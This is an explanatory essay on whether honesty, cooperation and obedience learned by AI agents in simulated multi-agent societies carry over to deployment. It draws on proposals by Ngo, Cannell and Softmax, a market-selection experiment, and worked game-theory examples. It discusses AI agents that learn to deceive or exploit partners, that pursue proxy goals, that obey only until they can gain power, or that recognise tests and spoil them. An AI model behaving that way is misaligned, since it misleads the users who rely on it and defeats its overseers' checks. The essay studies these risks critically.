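# Do values formed in multi-agent training sandboxes survive in real deployment?

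## What a multi-agent training sandbox is and what it means for a value to survive

A multi-agent training sandbox is a simulated environment, closed off from the world, in which developers train or select an AI agent while it interacts with other agents. An agent is a program that acts over many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, with tools such as web search attached. Older agents are often small networks trained by trial and error, without any text. The other agents in the sandbox may be copies of the one being trained or selected, different models or simple scripted programs. They trade, bargain, vote or compete for food, depending on the game. Some researchers have proposed using whole simulated societies as sandboxes.

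Other agents are useful in training because they supply problems that nobody has to write by hand. In self-play, where an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, the opponent improves as the agent does. Richard Ngo argued in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that in richer worlds the other agents would shape behaviour more than the reward function does. Agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might learn to communicate, form coalitions or lie to rivals, because competition for the food makes these behaviours worthwhile. People often call what an agent learns this way its values, but researchers can measure only dispositions, which are stable tendencies to act in a certain way towards others, seen in behaviour across many situations.

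A sandbox is open-ended when it keeps posing new problems, mostly because the other agents keep adapting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) gives a stricter and more general definition, in which a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Both conditions concern the observer's error in predicting the product at time T after seeing everything up to time t. Novelty means that, for any fixed t, there is always a later product with a higher expected error. Learnability means that the expected error at T falls as t grows. A television showing random static stops being novel once the viewer has learned the distribution. If it keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels, its output isn't learnable, since the old channels don't help the viewer predict the next. The successive versions of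 AlphaGo, the Go program that trained by self-play, meet both conditions for human observers.

Open-ended sandboxes can also stop producing new behavior. AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a 3D world, showed little that was new after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits in the tasks and the size of the network. Most of the sandboxes that researchers have studied closely are far simpler, often a single game with fixed rules. In an open-ended sandbox, nobody can list beforehand the situations the agent will meet, so whoever has to approve the agent must rely on the logs instead of a specification.

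### Three ways to shape an agent, and where the result sits

In reinforcement learning, the agent plays a game and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's partners influence its training by affecting its score. If they respond to a broken promise by refusing to deal, breaking promises scores badly and becomes rarer. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models this way on small bargaining games. The simplest version, naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, trains each agent on its own reward as if the others were a fixed part of the environment. But the others are learning too, so behaviour that scored well early in training may score badly later. Agents that face only the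 latest versions of themselves can also become weak against older versions, so Piche and colleagues drew some opponents from a store of past copies.

What the agent has learned is then stored in its weights, in this case in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an unchanged base model. A buyer who received only the base model would get none of what the agent learned.

Developers can also change the population of agents without changing any individual agent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put twenty agents to work on arithmetic problems. All twenty ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each task. For each agent that went bankrupt and dropped out, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors, had a language model reword that survivor's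 prompt, and started a new agent with that version. The agents never learned the payment rule, got no feedback and had no memory, so the population adapted through changes in its set of prompts, not through anything individual agents learned.

Selection pressure is the rule, stated or not, that decides which agents or behaviours a developer keeps and copies. Its effect is easy to confuse with drift. A language model that rewords prompts may have biases, such as a preference for longer instructions, and over many generations these would change the population even without selection by the market. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral control with the same copying and rewording but no selection. In each round, two agents dropped out at random, and their replacements came from randomly chosen parents. Selection can also act on weights. A developer who trains ten models and ships the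 one with the best score has applied selection pressure, perhaps without thinking of it as selection.

In the remaining method, the agent does the editing. In the Bidding Arena from *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents compete for a client's contract, each with a private profile of what it can deliver. After a session, the agent reads the record of both agents' moves, draws a lesson, and rewrites its system instructions to reflect it, while its weights stay the same. Other designs keep the instructions fixed and add to a memory. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) describes four such systems, which store past experience outside the model and insert the relevant pieces into its input when a new task arrives.

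Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that, chance aside, a language model's reply depends on its weights and its context, meaning all the text in front of the model at that moment. Where a value is stored therefore matters, because starting a new conversation with nothing carried over clears the context but leaves the weights unchanged. Honesty trained into the weights moves with the model. If the honesty comes from a prompt, it survives only if the buyer runs that prompt, and a buyer will usually want to write a different one. If it is stored in a memory file, it lasts until somebody clears the file or later entries crowd it out.

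Prompts can have a large effect on the values a model shows. *EigenBench* (2025) reports a test of five models with each of five persona prompts, in which the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in the models' scores on a set of values and the underlying model for 21%. Prompts and memories are easier to inspect than weights because a person can read them, while nobody can yet read a disposition from the weights in the same way.

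### The prisoner's dilemma, and what to count

Much of the research on these questions uses social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone acts that way. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars that each hurry their own passenger and together cause a traffic jam. The standard simple example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and score as follows, with the agent's points first.

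| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, their combined score is 2, compared with 6 if both cooperate.

When the game is repeated, cooperating can score higher than defecting, but only if the partner remembers earlier rounds. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good, and that after each round another one follows with probability p. Steady cooperation scores an average total of 3/(1 − p) points. Defecting throughout scores 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an average total of 5 + p/(1 − p). Cooperation therefore scores higher when p exceeds one half. Against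 a partner with no memory, defection scores higher at any p. So a purely selfish learner can end up cooperating in every round, and its moves would look the same as those of an agent with a settled tendency to cooperate.

Language models' training text contains many discussions of this game, so a model may just repeat what it has read. To reduce that chance, Piche and colleagues removed the game's name from the instructions and relabelled the two moves A and B.

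Outside a two-by-two table, the terms need definitions that an observer can apply to a transcript. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) defines cooperation as working with another agent towards an outcome that benefits both. It scores separately whether the agent attempted a behaviour, whether it carried the behaviour out, and whether the behaviour worked. Separate scores are most useful for bad behaviours, because an agent that tries to cheat alert simulated partners and fails every time has a success rate of zero but may still be a poor choice for dealing with trusting customers.

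Deception is harder to define, because the everyday word implies an intention. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) instead defines it by its effects, as the regular production of false beliefs in others that serve some end other than finding out what is true. To count cases, an observer must know what was true and what the agent could have known. The Bidding Arena therefore uses an auditing model that has access to the private profiles. It records the share of sessions with at least one falsehood, the average number of distinct deceptive claims per session, and the share of conversational turns that contain any such claims.

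*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a behavioural test of belief that helps separate honest mistakes from deception. An agent believes something if it acts as though it were true and would act differently on observing that it was false. A seller that says stock is low but sets its prices as if the warehouse were full is deceiving. If it also prices as if stock were low, it has probably misread the inventory.

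Exploitation means gaining at the expense of a partner who cooperates, trusts or understands less. In the table, it is the lower left cell, 5 against 0. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) tests for it in games where agents can cooperate to different degrees. One agent halves its contribution while the others keep theirs, and the move counts as exploitative if that agent gains and the others lose. Because the moves are fixed, the test shows whether the game allows exploitation, not whether a trained agent would choose it. Measuring the agent's choices requires counting how often it defects on a cooperating partner in each round. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3-BENCH* that an agent may look cooperative for several rounds and then exploit the trust at a critical moment, which an average over the whole game can easily hide. *Fig* uses "exploitation" to mean the use of loopholes in the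 rules.

### Strategy, habit and disposition

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a negotiating agent in a simulated marketplace where the other traders remember every lie and refuse to deal with the liar again. By the end of training, the agent no longer lies. The company then deploys it to negotiate with human customers, most of whom it will meet only once.

At least three kinds of agent could produce the clean record. The first is honest as a strategy, because lying would lose it business. The second is honest out of habit, with certain cues, such as the marketplace's message format or the line that introduces each trader, triggering truthful answers whatever the consequences. The third has a disposition to be honest, which holds when both the payoffs and the cues change. To tell them apart, the company has to vary payoffs and cues separately.

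| What lies behind the honesty | Familiar cues, but lying now pays | New cues, lying still costs | New cues, and lying pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategy | Lies | Stays honest | Lies |
| Habit | Stays honest | May lapse | May lapse |
| Disposition | Stays honest | Stays honest | Stays honest |

The column in which only the payoffs change adapts outcome devaluation, a procedure from psychology that Schulz and Scheuber describe. The experimenter makes the outcome of a trained action worthless and watches whether the action stops, which means it was goal-directed, or continues, which means it was habitual. The agent must be able to know that the payoffs have changed, for instance from a plain statement that these traders keep no records. Otherwise a strategist will stay honest because it doesn't know about the change. The test should also give no feedback, because feedback would make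 it another round of training.

Training alone does little to distinguish the three. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that selection acts on behaviour, so quite different motivations can fit the same training equally well and produce different behaviour only in deployment. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term proxy goal for a goal that leads to much the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations but to radically different behaviour in some new ones. "Avoid being caught lying" is such a proxy for "be honest", and if every lie is detected in training, both goals earn the same score. A commenter on Ngo's essay raised the same worry about obedience. If agents follow instructions because the simulation kills those that disobey, they have no reason to keep following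 them outside it.

An agent that is honest only as a strategy can still be worth buying. If it will work where customers leave reviews and contracts are binding, the reasons that kept it honest in the sandbox still apply. The danger is that the buyer doesn't know its honesty depends on those reasons. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) stresses that a finite set of tests can't prove that a disposition exists, since two systems may behave alike in every condition tested and differ elsewhere. It also suggests pushing the agent off course for a while, then releasing it to see whether it returns. This check measures only stability, because an agent may return just as reliably to a bad tendency.

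Asking the agent about its values is no substitute for any of this. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* that models' self-reports poorly predicted the advice they gave.

### What counts as survival

A tendency survives if the agent shows it both before and after leaving the sandbox, measured the same way each time, and if it differs from what the parent model does. The parent model is the model that developers trained in the sandbox to make the agent, as it was before that training. People often leave out this comparison, but without it the other measurements can't show whether the tendency came from the sandbox. Language models are already fairly cooperative and honest from earlier training, so an agent that treats customers fairly may not have learned to do so from the simulated traders.

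A first answer needs only four measurements, taken on the agent and its parent both inside and outside the sandbox. If the negotiating agent is honest in 95% of sandbox deals and its parent in 80%, the sandbox has added 15 points. If the agent is then honest in 82% of deals with real customers and the parent in 80%, 13 of those 15 points are gone, though most people would conclude from the 82% that the agent's honesty had held up fairly well.

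Schulz and Scheuber's standard is to compare an agent with an identical copy that lacks the history in question. The copy runs under the same conditions, and it runs repeatedly because the same model can answer the same input differently each time. If selection or self-rewriting has changed only a prompt, the baseline is the same model with the original prompt. They also ask whether an ability or a disposition has changed. An agent that stops cooperating with strangers may have become selfish, or it may no longer understand what its partners are proposing, and these problems need different fixes.

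Settings outside the sandbox can differ from training a little or a lot. Any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it later meets is a distribution shift. Leibo and colleagues divide these shifts into changes in the physical environment, such as weather or lighting, and changes in how the surrounding individuals behave. The mildest social test introduces a held-out partner, which is another agent or a person that the agent never met in training. A new task is a bigger step, and real users with their own money at stake are a bigger one still. Performance in a new setting without further training there is called zero-shot transfer. A claim that a value survives should include the setting in which its survival was measured.

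A claim that a value survived should also give a date, because an agent that keeps writing to its own memory after release can keep changing, and measurements taken at deployment will describe it less accurately over time.

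## Deciding what a simulated society is meant to teach

A developer can check whether a value survived only after someone specifies which value the sandbox was meant to teach. The main proposals share the language of cooperation, but their aims differ more than that language suggests. Richard Ngo wanted agents that obey humans. Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, wanted designs for agents that serve the values of others. The research lab Softmax wants agents that can come to share goals with whoever they live among. An agent could satisfy one of these aims and fail another. For example, a perfectly obedient agent will cheat a supplier if its owner tells it to, while an altruistic one may refuse.

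### Making obedience pay

The tasks in a rich simulated world have little to do with real work, so it is often unclear whether an action there counts as good behaviour. Ngo therefore proposed in *Multi-agent safety* that developers reward a motive instead. Humans or their avatars would give instructions inside the simulation, and agents would receive a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying. Many instructions should conflict with what the agents already want, such as hoarding food, because otherwise an agent could collect the reward while pursuing its old goals. Some could even be orders that nobody would want an agent to follow in the real world.

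The rest of Ngo's sequence *Shaping safer goals*, which began in 2020, explores ways to build the society so that obedience is useful in itself. In the main design, a planner receives detailed instructions for a task too complicated for it to do alone. A worker earns the same reward as the planner but never sees the instructions, only short commands and feedback. The instructions and the reward change partway through an episode, so a worker that stops listening loses reward. Each worker also serves many planners, which keeps it from just learning one planner's habits. If a worker develops an unintended goal, such as gathering resources, Ngo hopes that in at least one environment pursuing it will earn less reward than obeying.

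The idea that structure can have this effect comes from work on the evolution of altruism, in particular a model by Fletcher and Doebeli that relies on assortment, meaning that cooperators meet one another more often than chance predicts. The prisoner's dilemma table in the previous section shows how this works. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x cooperates. A cooperator then averages 3(r + (1 − r)x) points and a defector 1 + 4(1 − r)x. With the same payoffs throughout, defectors always score higher below r = 1/3, and cooperators always do above r = 1/2. However, assortment favours cooperation in a world where cooperators mostly meet their own type, and a customer is not of the agent's type.

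Elsewhere in the sequence, Ngo hopes that some of what the agent learned will not survive later training. He ranks four kinds of training from the safest and hardest to the easiest and most dangerous: answering questions in text, limited tasks such as games, general tasks in large simulations, and competition among many agents. Competition may speed up learning, but it may also teach deception and aggression. Training would therefore start with competition and move to the safer kinds as the agent became more capable, on the hypothesis that the safer kinds are hard mainly at the beginning. The agent would have to keep its skills through each move while its aggression faded.

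Ngo's own argument in *Multi-agent safety* makes that separation doubtful. He imagines an agent that learned to amass resources over a very long training and then gets a little more training as a company's chief executive. Training had rewarded the old goal all along, and the agent can keep it by making one more inference, that obeying for now is the best way to gain power later. Ngo suggested removing the part of the network responsible for goals before each move, if researchers can find it. He also noted that developers of language models go in the opposite direction, from text to reinforcement learning on tasks. The sequence reports no experiments, and Ngo describes all of its techniques as speculative brainstorming.

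### Testing designs for altruism in a sealed world

In Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox is a simulation sandbox. Cannell wants to test designs for minds, meaning the network's architecture and how it learns, more than individual agents. Small societies of agents grow up in sealed worlds, panels of human judges score how the agents treat one another, and developers keep the designs that do well. In most cases developers take only the score out of the simulation. The agent that people eventually use would come from another training run outside the simbox, unless developers can transfer some of what the simulated agents learned. So in the main version of the plan, no agent's values have to survive the move out of the simbox, but the design has to produce altruism again in a world with people in it.

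The proposed mechanism starts with a selfish agent driven first by empowerment, which roughly means keeping as many future options open as possible. Without some such drive, the agent would learn too slowly. To predict others, the agent has to model what they want, and Cannell expects this to happen without special effort. The hard part is connecting that model to the agent's own motives, because nobody knows in advance where in the network that model will form.

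Cannell's answer is "correlation-guided proxy matching". A newborn baby has a crude detector for face-like patterns, which is accurate enough to help the brain find and connect to the much better face detector it learns later. Developers could build a similarly crude circuit for "what others want" by training an initial set of agents, locating the relevant part of their networks, and copying a pruned version into the next generation. The agent's goal would then shift towards a weighted average of what others want, or towards their empowerment, which is easier to estimate. If this shift happens too early, the agent may learn badly, while a late shift would leave developers with a powerful selfish agent. Cannell credits Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques with showing that agents can learn to increase others' options in simple environments, though their work did not include finding the right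 circuit inside a complex learned model.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how changing an agent's goal would change its behaviour. If its partner cooperates, an agent that maximises its own points plus w times its partner's gets a value of 3 + 3w from cooperating and 5 from defecting. It therefore cooperates whenever w is above two thirds, even if the two will never meet again. Over many rounds a selfish agent may make the same moves, so Cannell wants a final test in which future rewards give it no reason to cooperate. The winner of a simulated world gains great magical powers and must choose between resurrecting everyone else at the cost of its own life and keeping permanent power over the world. The simulators can also copy the losers out of the simulation and ask which winner's world they would like to return to.

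Testing agents in a simulated society works only if they don't know they are being tested. Cannell wants worlds without computers, and preferably without gods who judge altruism, since an agent that expects a reward in heaven has a selfish reason to be kind. These conditions exclude ordinary language-model agents, whose training text is full of computers, simulations and discussions of AI testing. Cannell advises against putting a capable agent trained on much of the internet into a simbox, partly because it could realize that it is in a test and so spoil the results. A developer could reuse the scenarios with most agents now on sale, but couldn't keep the test secret from them, and the scenarios depend on that secrecy for their value.

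### From recorded conversations to leagues of games

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Alignment, an early method for language models with a more modest aim. In a society of language models, one agent drafted an answer to a sensitive question, its neighbours criticised and rated the draft, and the agent revised it. The researchers then trained another model on the drafts, ratings and revisions. That model did better than those trained with rival methods on alignment benchmarks and in human ratings. But it learned which answers a group of language models preferred without ever having to deal with partners itself, so there is no reason to expect its training to tell us much about how it would bargain.

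Softmax has gone back to live interaction. Its April 2025 mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as interdependent individuals taking on a shared goal, the flourishing of the whole group. Its model is the body, in which liver cells and muscle cells do different jobs for the same organism. Softmax plans to start by using reinforcement learning in simple game worlds to teach agents to align with each other in small groups. It would then treat each successful group as a larger agent and use the behaviour of many such groups to train the next stage, until the agents can align organically with humans. Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI follows rules or a person at the top. That arrangement fails when the rules or the person are wrong, and Softmax thinks this becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter.

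The biological evidence is weaker than it sounds. A critic on the forum LessWrong observed that evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so its failure to use hierarchical design doesn't show that such design is worse. It is also unclear who belongs to the group. A body loses cells all the time without harm, and an agent devoted to a group's flourishing might regard a single customer as similarly expendable.

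*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) presents Softmax's case for training models on social life instead of relying on what they have read about it. In the poll it discusses, everyone presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everybody lives; otherwise only those who pressed red do. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red, because red is safe whatever the others do. Agarwal cautions that small changes in wording alter the answers. The essay proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution" as a remedy and compares it to programming, where models picked up some skill from reading code but became much more reliable once they trained on problems where a computer could run their answers.

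The analogy supports a claim about skill. A program that passes its tests does what the tests demand, but winning a bargaining game shows only that an agent bargains well. The same limit applies to Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark*, a suite of games that scores agents as teammates. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents gather resources, run machinery together and fend off hostile robots, communicating only by movement and emoji. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random and measures which ones make their teams do better. The simplest such measure is the average score of teams that include the agent minus the average score of teams that don't. Over many draws, the luck of having good teammates cancels out.

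That is a sensible way to find a good teammate. But because the whole team shares one score, an agent gains nothing by exploiting a teammate, so the benchmark can't show whether it would do so if it stood to gain. All the players so far are AI agents, though human participants are promised for later.

Softmax has since turned the idea into a product. Its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, offers competitive leagues in which people enter and improve coding agents. It states that cooperation and negotiation learned there "carry into the real world", but cites no study for this. Softmax's *Essays and research* list includes two October 2026 essays by David Bloomin and Emmett Shear. *Origins of Trust* contrasts two theories of where trust in AI systems comes from, and *The Field of AI Alignment* reviews the main approaches, including who funds them and where each is weakest.

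For now, the case that values learned in simulated societies transfer to deployment has to rest mostly on argument. Of these proposals, only Stable Alignment has reported results involving people, and those people rated written answers with nothing of their own at stake. Ngo's and Cannell's proposals are still only designs. People take part in Softmax's leagues as owners of the agents, so the leagues don't test how the agents would treat customers. More experiments of the usual kind might not help much. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that toy dilemmas played by current language models can't give robust evidence about advanced agents in real settings, and recommends studying particular properties of agents instead of whole scenarios.

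### The argument for transfer

The proposals lean on different parts of the argument, which in full goes roughly like this:

1. An agent whose partners vary enough cannot get by on fixed responses, so it has to learn what others want.
2. The most successful way for it to use that knowledge is to care about what they want.
3. What it comes to care about is others in general, and that includes humans.
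4. It goes on caring when the others can no longer reward or punish it.

If all four hold, an agent raised among varied simulated partners will treat real users well. Nate Soares describes and rejects a similar argument in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022).

Variety plausibly forces an agent to model its partners. As Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2025) point out in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, there are too many possible games for anyone to learn a separate strategy for each. They built an agent that infers other agents' beliefs and desires from their behaviour, and it led to cooperation in their evolutionary simulations. In a sandbox with only a handful of partner types, an agent could memorise them instead.

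It is much less certain that an agent that models what others want will also care about them, since a con artist also needs to know what people want. A variety of partners can even make exploitation more rewarding. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma repeats for a long time, a share u of the partners are trusting and always cooperate, and the rest never cooperate again after one defection. An agent that always cooperates averages 3 points a round. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart gets 5 by defecting against the trusting partners and 3 by cooperating with the others, for an average of 3 + 2u. If one partner in five is trusting, that is 3.4. Cooperating with everyone scores higher again if the trusting partners look like the rest and make up less than half of the population, or if partners warn one another. So the designer has to consider what the agent can find out about its partners,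 as well as how many kinds there are.

Defenders of the argument can point to humans, who are fairly good at noticing when someone wants a deal but doesn't care about them. If faking is hard, caring may be the easiest way to look caring, and Soares grants that this is some evidence. But he lists other ways to win trust, such as a history of honesty or a mind that others can read, and any of these could give an agent the benefits of kindness without making it kind.

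Agents that learn self-preservation and resource-gathering first may also follow instructions only to serve those goals. When a commenter on *Multi-agent safety* raised this concern, Ngo replied that instructions introduced a fifth of the way through training should shape an agent's motives far more than a correction at the very end, and that developers can choose instructions that push against the earlier motives. He agreed that the concern remained. A buyer can at least ask when in training the instructions began and how often they conflicted with what the agent would otherwise have done.

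### Whether humans count as others

Ngo worried that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but still not want to obey humans, who are very different. He proposed training in many domains, some with humans directly involved, and testing thoroughly, but he expected human involvement to be too expensive for more than a small part of the training. Another commenter on his essay described how the training could make agents less willing to follow instructions. If a population obeys a voice from the sky, an agent can benefit by climbing a tree and shouting "bring food". Agents that survive this will distrust any instruction that isn't in the exact format they are used to, and a real customer's request may well not be in that format.

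Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built an agent that cooperates only with agents it infers are like itself. Whether it would cooperate with a human user depends on how it judges likeness. If it judges by how a partner plays, it might cooperate with a fair-minded human but not with one who is confused or in a hurry.

Soares suspects that human empathy depends on a quirk of the brain, which may model other people with the same machinery it uses to model itself, so imagining someone's pain triggers something like pain. An AI could represent itself and its users in quite different formats, in which case the same social training would have a different result. Cannell expects AI to be much more like us, since it will learn from human culture and, in his view, deep learning is gradually reverse-engineering the brain.

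The two views differ on how much of human social behaviour is inborn. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), argues that people have many specific innate drives, and that writing them all down would probably take thousands of lines of pseudocode. Cannell called that estimate reasonable, but replied that children learn the drive for status, for example, very early because it helps them control their surroundings. If Byrnes is right, human upbringing is a poor precedent for sandboxes, because children are born with drives that the simulated agents lack. Neither of them offers an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

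Other kinds of training have this problem too. Reece (2026), in *Alignment and distrust*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calling generalisation "the fundamental challenge of AI alignment", because smarter systems encounter situations less and less like their training. Training in a sandbox without humans makes the gap between training and deployment larger from the start.

### When the other party has no leverage

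Most simulated partners can retaliate when an agent treats them badly, but many customers can't, or won't notice that they should. This is a weakness in Cannell's design. For game-theoretic reasons, he would weight each person's wishes by how well aligned that person is with others, so that the agent doesn't end up serving the selfish. If the agent misjudged a user as selfish, it would give that user's interests less weight, and the user would have no way to penalise the mistake.

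Agarwal acknowledges that cooperation has often not extended beyond the group, and lists mass slavery and factory farming among the failures of human societies. Agarwal also warns that AI agents in an arms race might get better at defecting and hiding their motives, and ends the essay by suggesting that humans may someday be the vulnerable cooperators in the button poll.

One participant in LessWrong discussions of this problem argued that a strong agent has reason to help weaker ones because it may meet someone stronger, who might follow the same rule. This gives an agent reason to behave well while it thinks a stronger party may exist, much as belief in the judging gods that Cannell wants to keep out of the simbox would. Another participant suggested imagining the kindest person one knows with enormous power and without the human drives that power corrupts. Such a person would plausibly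 stay kind, but the example assumes a kind person at the start, and the earlier steps of the argument were supposed to show how training produces one.

An agent may also reconsider what it has learned. Soares imagines an AI whose kindness applies only when a smiling human is in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it could extend the kindness to people it can't see, or drop it altogether. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of Softmax, is more hopeful about agents that keep thinking. In an exchange with a critic, who posted it on LessWrong, he argued that once agents share goals closely enough, getting smarter helps them stay aligned. But this requires every agent to keep aligning itself, and any step can go wrong.

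Shear concluded that organic alignment fails like cancer, when one member grows at the expense of the whole, while hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. The critic replied that Shear's approach depends on attack not being much easier than defence, because otherwise a single defector could do great damage before the others stopped it. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that mostly try to cooperate and an immune system for the ones that don't. The critic still objected that if attackers have a large enough advantage, such a defence offers little protection and gives a false sense of security.

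The immune system matters more immediately to someone buying an agent, because it doesn't come with the agent. A company that licenses the negotiating agent from the previous section doesn't get the traders who refused to deal with liars. It would have to do some policing itself, or have the agent tested among partners who cannot police it.

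## Working out what the survival rule selects for

A developer may build a simulated society to breed honesty and still get something else, because the population changes according to the rule that decides which agents leave copies. Someone who reads that rule carefully can often predict the direction of change before the first run. To do so, they need to know how an agent's behaviour affects the number of copies it leaves and how those copies differ from the original.

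### The Price equation

Biologists combine these two things in the Price equation, named after George Price. For any measurable trait z, such as the share of an agent's statements that are true, it gives the change from one generation to the next:

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w + E(w Δz) / mean w

Here w is the number of copies an agent leaves, counting the agent itself if it stays in the population, and Δz is the average trait value of its copies minus its own. Cov(w, z) is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The selection term is this covariance divided by the mean of w. The transmission term is the average change in the trait during copying, weighted by the number of copies each agent leaves.

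Take four agents that differ in honesty.

| Agent | Honesty (z) | Copies (w) | w × z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 1 | 0.35 |

The covariance is the mean of the products minus the product of the means, 0.35 − 0.50 × 1 = −0.15. Since mean w is 1, selection moves average honesty from 0.50 to 0.35. Suppose a language model rewords each prompt as it copies it, and the rewording happens to add 0.05 to honesty. The new average is 0.40. A developer who looked only at the averages would see a fall of 0.10 and underestimate the selection against honesty by a third. If the rewording added 0.20, average honesty would rise to 0.55 even though the survival rule selects against it.

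Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that the equation requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not genes, so it covers prompts and weights as well as animals. The equation is true by definition, so to predict anything with it, one has to work out w from the survival rule. One has to do so again as the population changes, because lying may help an agent survive more among trusting agents than among suspicious ones.

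Chance can also change the average. If each of the four copies had a parent drawn at random, the new average would have a standard deviation of about 0.11 around 0.50, so a fall of 0.15 in a single run is weak evidence that the rule selects against honesty. A neutral control, which keeps the copying but removes the selection, helps with both problems. Its average change over many runs estimates the transmission term, and the spread between runs shows how far chance alone can move the population's average.

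### A market that charged for words

Pilgrim and colleagues published such a comparison in October 2026. Their twenty arithmetic agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and inherited only a system prompt. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for 25 rounds per run. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per round for submitting an answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents lost 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they faced no fines but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote.

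The payment rules are simple enough that we can work out in advance what they select for. In the market where errors cost money, an agent breaks even by getting 80% of its answers right. In the market where tokens cost money, it breaks even by using 100 tokens a round, and a wrong answer earns as much as a right one. The average starting agent was right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens a round, so it would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

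| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per task, first to last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Every run of the accuracy market ended at or above every run of the token market on both measures. The neutral control's rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.117), but with only ten runs, it could still be real. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that the rewording may have favoured more elaborate prompts.

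Comparing the markets with the neutral control reverses which selection effect looks stronger. From start to end, the gain under selection for accuracy was 57 points and the loss under accidental selection against it was 27. Measured against where the neutral runs ended, the gain is 27 points and the loss 57. This probably understates the effect of selection in the accuracy market, which had little room to rise above 94% and replaced only 0.74 agents per round, so any bias in the rewording had fewer chances to build up there. The control is a fairer comparison for the token market, because the neutral runs replaced two agents per round and the token market replaced almost the same number. Token use in the accuracy market did not end significantly above the control, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes to selection and leave that one open.

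The agents did not know the payment rule, so the population adapted only through replacement. Agents with wordy prompts went bankrupt sooner, and the program replaced them with variants of agents with terser prompts. By the end, prompts in the token market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the token market's ten runs, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

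An auditor who searched these agents' reasoning for a plan to cheat would not find one, because there was none. Testing several survivors also provides less evidence than it seems to, since they may be closely related.

### Traits that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though the market had no rule about accuracy. Token use and accuracy are correlated traits, meaning that they change together because they share a mechanism. A model gets a long multiplication right more often when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. The correlation was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral control, so it came from the model and not from the markets.

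The Price equation shows how the effect works. Suppose the survival rule sets the number of copies, w, from a single trait z, with w = a + bz. For any other trait y, the covariance with copies is then Cov(w, y) = b Cov(z, y). Selection therefore changes the average of y whenever y and z are correlated in the population, even if y itself has no effect on survival. A developer can measure Cov(z, y) before selection by running a few dozen varied prompts and checking which traits rise and fall together.

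The same could happen to the negotiating agent from the earlier example. If the marketplace copied whichever traders closed deals fastest, and checking the warehouse took time, later generations might skip the check and promise goods that weren't there, even if false promises never won a sale. Removing the profit from lying would not help much, because those traders survived by being fast. The developer would have to penalize false statements or reward checking.

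Pilgrim and colleagues' result is only suggestive about social dispositions, because the agents never traded or talked with one another, the task was arithmetic, and a single model supplied both the agents and the rewording.

### Generosity among strangers

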